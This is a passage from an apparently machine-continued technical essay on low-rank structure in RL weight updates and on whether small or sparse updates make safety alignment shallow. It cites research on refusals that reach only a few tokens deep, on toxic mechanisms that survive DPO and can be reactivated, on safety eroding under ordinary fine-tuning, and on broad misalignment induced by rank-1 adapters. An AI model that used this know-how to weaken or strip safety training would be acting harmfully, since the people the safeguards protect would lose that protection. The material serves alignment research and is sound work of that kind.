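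PiSSA gave no clear gain over LoRA in any setting, and it often collapsed early at the higher learning rates. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a high rate forces PiSSA to change the principal directions. Another possible cause, as in Yin and colleagues' runs, is that PiSSA's larger starting values make it learn faster at a given rate. Either could explain why most collapses came at high rates. One could test this by training an adapter that starts from random directions but has entries as large as PiSSA's. If it trained normally at the rates where PiSSA collapsed, the cause would be PiSSA's directions.

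MiLoRA also failed, although it should do well if the theory is right, because it starts from the smallest singular components of W. Yin and colleagues argue that gradients shifted it back toward W's largest directions. If so, full training should show the same shift, but their full-parameter update was evenly spread.

Zhu and colleagues also use their theory to suggest why rank-1 LoRA can match full training: RL's updates lie outside W's principal directions and barely change its singular values, so a small adapter can approximate them. This explanation is incomplete, because an update spread over thousands of minor directions is just as hard to approximate with one direction as an update spread over thousands of major ones. It works only if a few of the update's own directions are enough to produce the gain.

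### Rebuilding the gain from one direction

Cai and colleagues tested this on models already trained with full-parameter RL, using PPO, GRPO and three related algorithms. For each matrix, they kept only the largest term of the update, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the pre-RL weights. They evaluated the resulting models on reasoning problems with checkable answers.

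The rebuilt models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy on average. Models trained by supervised learning needed many more directions, but their updates were also far larger, so lengthening one direction to match that size may have pushed the model too far. Trying several lengths for the supervised models would test this.

The lengthening changes what the result means. The largest term has to grow by a factor of 1/√(its share of the squared size). If its share is 4%, the rebuilt model moves five times as far in that direction as RL did, and if its share is 1%, ten times as far. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on similar models, finds that the smaller directions hold almost all of the update's size and that the largest direction, at its original length, is too small to have an effect.

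So the trained model's gain can't come from that one direction alone. Cai and colleagues also tried other single directions and found that several of the larger ones improved reasoning too, though less than the largest did. Most likely, many directions of the update change the model's behaviour in similar ways, and one of them can substitute for the rest if it is large enough. Performance peaked when the rebuilt update was about 0.7 times the size of the full one.

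The 99.17% is also a ratio of accuracies, not a share of the improvement, and the two can differ widely. A second experiment in the same paper shows by how much. The team tracked the largest direction over the first 40% of training on Qwen3-8B-Base, fitted a straight line relating its position to accuracy, and extended the line to predict the final update. These are average scores on six benchmarks:

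| Algorithm | At 40% of training | Predicted from there | Full training | Share of full accuracy | Share of the remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 | 99.9% | 99% |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 95.9% | 66% |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 95.5% | 47% |

The last two columns are calculated from the scores. With RLOO, an algorithm that also compares responses to the same prompt, the prediction reached over 95% of the final accuracy but achieved less than half of the gain from the remaining training. The team fitted the line using accuracy on MATH-500, which is one of the six benchmarks, so the averages may also be slightly inflated.

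### What the lengthened direction costs

Ye and colleagues applied the same procedure to released models and tested abilities other than mathematics. In the four models trained only by RL with verifiable rewards, keeping one direction lowered scores by 2.6 to 3.1 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 3.8 to 4.5 points on SafetyBench, a set of safety questions. Instruction-following scores fell by 3.5 to 7.2 points in three of these models and rose by 3.0 in the fourth.

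They conclude that the discarded directions preserve the model's other abilities. But the model had those abilities before RL, without any of these directions. The lengthened direction is a more likely cause of the damage, since the rebuilt model moves much further along it than the RL model did. The smaller directions may still help by cancelling side effects of the largest one. Adding the largest direction at several lengths, with and without the others, would show which explanation is right.

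In another experiment, they reduced the accumulated update to its largest direction every ten steps during GRPO training. On number puzzles and school mathematics, the policy earned less reward in training than with ordinary GRPO but scored almost as well on test problems. They interpret this as a sign that ordinary RL overfits its training reward. The result also shows that learning can continue when the update is repeatedly cut back to rank one. However, scores on SafetyBench dropped clearly.

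### Different updates can earn the same reward

There is a simpler answer to the puzzle, which doesn't depend on any special structure in RL updates. The average reward is one number, while a 4,096-wide matrix has 16.8 million entries. Let G be the gradient of the average reward with respect to W. A small update raises the reward by about

Σ Gᵢⱼ · ΔWᵢⱼ

summed over all the entries. Any two updates with the same sum give the same gain, to a first approximation, and one of them always has rank one. It points along G's largest singular direction, and its length is the required gain divided by G's largest singular value. If G is spread over many directions, this update has to be long, and the approximation may then fail. That is why the existence of a rank-one match has to be tested by training.

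Two updates can produce identical outputs for an input without being similar. For example, one update might add t to each diagonal entry of a 4,096-wide matrix, while another adds t/4,096 to every entry. For an input whose entries are all 1, both add t to every output. The first update has rank 4,096 and the second has rank one. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, is 1/64, or about 0.016. For an input that alternates between 1 and −1, the first update changes every output and the second changes none. Two policies can therefore give the same outputs on the training prompts but different outputs on other prompts.

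Ye and colleagues compared a trained rank-1 adapter with the largest direction of a full-parameter update and report a similarity near zero in every layer. If they used the formula as printed, this result isn't evidence that the two methods find different solutions. The usual cosine similarity uses the sum of the entry-by-entry products, but their formula uses the norm of those products. For two identical 4,096 × 4,096 matrices whose entries all have the same magnitude, it gives 1/4,096 instead of 1.

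Their angle measurements avoid this problem. The adapter and the full update were consistently closer in their output vectors than in their input vectors. The team attributes this to errors at a layer's output pointing in fairly consistent directions, while its inputs vary with the text.

### Comparing two updates

To check whether LoRA and full training made the same change, a developer should work from 32-bit weights. For full training, that means saving the master weights before and after RL. For LoRA, it means computing the update, (α/r) · BA, before merging. Each measurement also needs a baseline, because even unrelated updates to matrices this large have predictable similarities.

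| What to find out | Measurement | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the update? | Root of the summed squared entries, divided by the same figure for W | The other update |
| How concentrated is it? | Share of squared size in the top 1, 8 and 32 directions | A random update of the same size |
| Do the two point the same way? | Ordinary cosine, and angles between their top directions | Two full-parameter runs with different seeds |
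| Does it avoid W's principal directions? | Share of the update in W's top k directions | k divided by the number of directions |
| Which directions produce the gain? | Share of the reward gain kept by the top directions, at several lengths | Other directions at the same lengths |
| Do the policies behave alike? | KL divergence between them, on training prompts and on others | Two full-parameter runs with different seeds |

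The runs with different seeds matter most. If two full-parameter runs that differ only in seed reach the same reward, and their weight updates have a cosine similarity of 0.1, then a similarity of 0.1 between a LoRA update and a full-parameter update is not evidence that LoRA learned something different.

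## What small or sparse updates say about shallow alignment

If RL leaves most of a model's stored weights unchanged, one might conclude that alignment training is shallow. The reasoning would be that changing few weights changes little of the model's computation, so later training can easily undo the behaviour that RL taught.

Researchers use "shallow" to mean at least three things: that training changed few weights, that it changed only the first few tokens of a response, or that it left old mechanisms in place and taught the model to avoid them. Evidence for one of these isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

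The claim about weights comes mainly from the counts by Mukherjee and colleagues, but they suggest that RL may preserve a model's earlier abilities because it updates fewer weights. This suggestion doesn't address whether the results of RL survive later training, which is what the argument about shallowness is about.

### Alignment that is a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety alignment shallow if it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, just enough to start a refusal. They compared the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests. The aligned Llama model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

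To find out where the aligned and base models differ, the team took harmful answers that another model had written. At each position k in an answer y to a request x, they computed

KL( π_aligned(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

which compares the two models' next-token probabilities after the same harmful text. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

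For example, suppose the base model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.7, the aligned model gives it 0.0007, and the two agree on the probability of every later token. The aligned model is then a thousand times less likely to write the whole answer, but once it has written the first token, it continues as the base model would.

RLHF can easily produce this pattern, because the reward model scores only what the policy writes. A policy that starts 99.9% of its responses with a refusal has almost no chance to learn how to recover from a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues note that supervised examples have the same gap, since people don't naturally write answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals.

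Starting the base Llama model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" by itself reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model had already learned from pretraining how refusals usually continue.

As a remedy, the team trained the aligned Llama model on 256 recovery examples, each combining a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The model learned to refuse immediately half the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer otherwise. To preserve its other behaviour, the team mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's original answers. The training greatly increased the KL divergence from the base model at later token positions. Given 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully in 42–57% of cases, and the retrained model in 3–5%. The win rate on ordinary instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

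The remedy works through the training examples and sets no minimum on how many weights must change, so depth in tokens is separate from the number of changed weights. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) offers similar evidence for preference training. It measured how strongly standard DPO and a version that trains in stages each suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses. Between token positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version.

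A model's alignment can also look shallower in its outputs than in its internal state. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through responses and examined the model's hidden state there. The further a harmful response had gone, the more clearly the hidden state distinguished it from harmless text. The hidden state at ordinary response tokens distinguished the two much less clearly. The model therefore still carried information about harm deep into the response, even where that information had little influence on the next token.

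### Old mechanisms that stay in place

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what preference training does inside a model. They used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small 24-layer model, to produce less toxic text.

The output of a feed-forward block in this model is a weighted sum of vectors:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

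Here σ is the block's activation function. The vectors kᵢ and vᵢ are weights, so they are the same for every input. Each vᵢ makes certain tokens more probable, and mᵢ sets how strongly it does so for the current input x. Some of the vᵢ vectors promoted insults and swear words.

DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Yet the weights hardly changed. All the weight vectors, including the toxic ones, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in x, which lowered mᵢ for the toxic vectors. To confirm that the old mechanism was still there, the team reactivated it without retraining, and the score rose back to 0.458.

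The model's behaviour changed substantially while the stored mechanism remained. This supports the idea that small updates can leave old mechanisms in place, but the evidence comes from one narrow behaviour in one small model, trained with DPO instead of RL with a reward model.

An update can also remove a mechanism by changing very few weights. Lee and colleagues identified 128 toxic vectors of 1,024 weights each. Setting them all to zero would change 131,072 weights, or 0.07% of the weights in the model's feed-forward blocks. That update would be far sparser than any of the RL updates counted earlier, and it would delete the vectors instead of bypassing them. We therefore can't tell from the number of unchanged weights whether an old mechanism is still present.

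Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes were small and widely spread because DPO discourages drift from the original model. They contrast this with an earlier experiment on synthetic tasks, in which fine-tuning without a KL term added "wrappers" in the late layers. They didn't test this explanation, and a KL term limits changes to the outputs, not to the weights. A low learning rate could also have kept the changes small.

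Freezing layers makes training more likely to bypass toxic vectors. The most toxic vectors Lee and colleagues list are in layers 12 to 19. If a developer trained only the top four layers, those vectors would stay unchanged, and the layers below would activate them as before. Training could only make the top layers cancel the vectors' effect.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people.

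"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether alignment is shallow by training a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with supervised training and no RL. People judged the model's answers equal to or better than those of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, on 65% of 300 prompts, and equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43%. With 13 safety examples in its training data, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

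Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that judging chat answers exaggerates how much a model can learn from so few examples. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems:

| Training data | Correct answers on GSM8K | Share of comparisons won, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 LIMA examples | 14.7% | 84.4% |
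| 1,000 mathematics problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong, probably because its answers read more like a chatbot's. In another test, most of the improvement in format came from the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the team added more. They conclude that the hypothesis is an oversimplification at best. But more training could just make an existing ability more reliable, so rising accuracy doesn't prove that the ability is new.

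Other critics have tried to separate superficial changes from deeper ones. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts a change as superficial if adjusting only the model's output layer can reproduce it. Such adjustments were enough for safety and for reducing toxic text, but not for school mathematics or truthfulness. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar division in a 1-billion-parameter model, where a little supervised training taught the form of an answer and RL with checkable rewards then improved the reasoning.

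Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give the hypothesis a precise form. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given access to θ

The program can contain a prompt, an adapter or compressed training data. The hypothesis is then that a short program with access to a pretrained model is enough for many difficult tasks. This also answers Raghavendra's objection, because a model can need little information to reach a good score on a task and much more to reach the best one.

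Nobody can compute the exact length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a given score, but any working program gives an upper limit. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised OLMo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, whereas none of the pretrained models tested scored above 29.6% without adaptation. The pretrained OLMo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, but after post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the drop in program length.

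Program length is a better measure of what adaptation adds than the number of changed weights. Full training may change every weight, but a short script and the training data are enough to reproduce the result. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate their largest dataset at 30 million bits, while storing one bit for each weight of their smallest model would take 3 billion bits. Program length doesn't measure how long an adapted model keeps its new behaviour.

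### Few changed weights, or many small changes?

The argument's first premise, that RL changes few weights, depends on numerical precision. Nearly all the 32-bit master weights changed in the runs that Hu and colleagues measured, so it is more defensible to say that RL changes most weights by small amounts.

LoRA doesn't guarantee small weight changes. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared LoRA with full-parameter training in safety training on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that LoRA changed the weights more in most layers. It also found that DPO changed them much less than supervised training on refusals, so the size of the changes may depend as much on the training method as on which weights are trainable.

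### How much a small update can change

The second step is the claim that a small update changes little of the computation. If "computation" means behaviour, there are clear counterexamples. Morris and colleagues substantially improved a model's mathematics by training only 13 parameters with a checkable reward. Because those parameters control changes to whole weight matrices, though, the result doesn't show that changing only a few stored weights would be enough.

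Rank-one adapters can also have effects far beyond their training data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) used supervised training on a narrow task involving insecure code, then tested whether Qwen2.5 models gave misaligned answers in general. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of misaligned answers among coherent prose responses fell from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64, and full-parameter training produced almost no broad misalignment. This pattern didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, where broad misalignment stayed at about 2% or below at every rank.

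A rank-one update isn't necessarily small in magnitude, either. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust this kind of misalignment is, used α = 256 for its rank-1 adapter and α = 64 for its rank-32 adapters. The usual α/r scaling would multiply their updates by 256 and 2, respectively. Some of the strong effects of rank-one adapters may therefore come from large changes in a single direction.

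The second step is more plausible if "computation" means the stored mechanisms, as the toxicity experiment shows. But even in that experiment, the model computed something different on the test prompts, because its inputs triggered the same vectors less strongly. To learn how much of the computation changed, researchers have to measure the model's internal activity as well as its weights.

### Whether aligned behaviour is easily lost

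The final step needs evidence from later training. A large update doesn't guarantee that behaviour will last. Supervised training changes most stored weights, yet models can still lose what it taught them. In the BERT experiment described earlier, the fully trained model forgot far more than the LoRA model as it learned new tasks.

Qi and colleagues measured how well safety survives ordinary fine-tuning. They trained two aligned models on dialogue summaries, database queries and school mathematics, none of which was meant to affect safety. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer:

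| Later training | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after | Gemma-7B before | Gemma-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 1.8% | 2.9% |

Llama lost much of its safety behaviour on two of the tasks. Gemma's changes are close to the sampling error, which is about 0.8 percentage points for a rate of 2% on 330 requests. The models differ in their pretraining and alignment, so we can't tell from this comparison why Gemma kept more of its safety behaviour. But the results show that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always erase aligned behaviour.

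The team then repeated the later training with a limit on how far the first five tokens could move from the aligned model's probabilities. The new loss multiplies each token's usual gradient by

w = 2σ( β · log[ π_aligned / π ] )

where σ is again the logistic function, π is the token's current probability and π_aligned is its probability under the aligned model. The multiplier starts at 1 and falls as training makes the token more probable. With β at 2, the value used for the second to fifth tokens, a token that has doubled in probability gets only 0.4 times the usual gradient. With β at 0.1, the value for later tokens, it still gets 0.97 times.

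With this limit, Llama's rate of harmful answers stayed at 3.2% or below on all three tasks. It learned to summarise almost as well as before, but its mathematics score rose only to 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The loss doesn't restrict which weights can change, so how long the model stayed safe depended heavily on which outputs the later training changed.

### The best case for the argument

Even so, a small change could be easier to reverse than a large one, because the weights have less far to move back. RL at a learning rate of 0.000001 would need about 40 steps to move a weight by 0.00004, but later supervised training at a learning rate of 0.00002 could reverse that change in about two steps.

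To undo the RL update, later training would also have to push the weights in the right direction. In a model with 7 billion weights, the cosine similarity between a random direction and the reverse of the RL update is typically only about 1/84,000 in size, so a random update 100 times as long as the RL update would typically reverse only about 0.1% of it. A random update might still damage the behaviour in other ways, and real training isn't random. For example, training on a dataset in which every answer gets straight to the task may make refusals less likely in general.

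The results that undermine the second step also partly support the argument. If training a few parameters can create a behaviour, changing a few might also be enough to remove it. But this also applies to models trained with full-parameter updates, because an adapter can change them just as easily. Aligned behaviour would then be fragile because the model is sensitive to certain small changes, regardless of the size of the update that taught the behaviour.

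### Comparing persistence under LoRA and full training

The closest evidence on whether LoRA-trained behaviour lasts longer comes from experiments on forgetting in supervised training. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA forgot less than full training after one task but more after a sequence of tasks. The paper links this to intruder dimensions, which LoRA often adds and which accumulate with each new task. These are large singular directions in the trained weights that don't resemble any in the pretrained ones. The BERT experiment found the opposite for a sequence of tasks.

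*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that, after safety training, rank-4 LoRA updates overlapped slightly less with the original weights than full updates did. The paper uses this to explain why the models kept their reasoning ability. The lower overlap might also help the safety behaviour last when later training changes the reasoning, but the overlap measurements don't test that.

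Most experiments on sequences of tasks also use the same training method for every task. If the LoRA model forgets less, the reason could be that it learned the earlier task more durably, or that training on the later task disturbed it less. A better experiment would vary the method for the earlier and later tasks separately.

A developer would start with one supervised model and train it against a learned reward model, using full-parameter training in some runs and LoRA in others. Each method would have its own tuned learning rate and at least three random seeds. The developer would then choose policies with similar judge win rates, refusal rates and drift, and merge the LoRA adapters into the model weights.

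Next, each policy would go through ordinary fine-tuning twice, once with full training and once with a new LoRA adapter. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used the LoRA version to test whether misaligned models could be realigned, merging the first adapter into the model and then training a new one with the same settings. The supervised model from before RLHF should go through the same fine-tuning as a control, since ordinary data may change its behaviour too.

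The share of the behaviour that survives is

retained = (aligned model after − control after) / (aligned model before − control before)

Suppose the aligned model declines 90% of harmful requests and the control declines 40%. After fine-tuning on summaries, they decline 75% and 35%. The gap has shrunk from 50 points to 40, so the retained share is 80%. The developer should calculate this share for helpfulness and tone as well as refusals, because these may depend on different parts of a response. As in other tests of forgetting, the developer should compare checkpoints that perform equally well on the new task.

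| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| LoRA-trained behaviour fades faster, whichever method comes later | Low-rank updates are easier to undo |
| Behaviour fades faster when the later training is full, whichever method taught it | The later training matters more |
| Both methods retain the same share at equal drift during later training | Drift matters more than which weights changed |

With three seeds and three fine-tuning datasets, the six policies would require 36 later runs, plus at least six for the control. Half of these, or at least 21, would use LoRA. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, a LoRA run took 20–75 minutes on one GPU, so 21 similar runs would take about 7 to 26 GPU-hours. The full-training runs and the original RLHF would take more GPU time.

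The same setup could test the effect of sparsity directly. After full-parameter RL, the developer keeps two copies of the policy, one with the 32-bit master weights and one with those weights rounded to bfloat16. Nearly every weight in the 32-bit copy differs from its starting value, while most weights in the rounded copy may be unchanged. If the model computes in bfloat16, both copies give identical outputs at first. The developer then trains both copies further in the same way, using 32-bit master weights that start from each copy's values. If the behaviour fades equally quickly in both, the share of unchanged weights has no effect of its own on how long the behaviour lasts.
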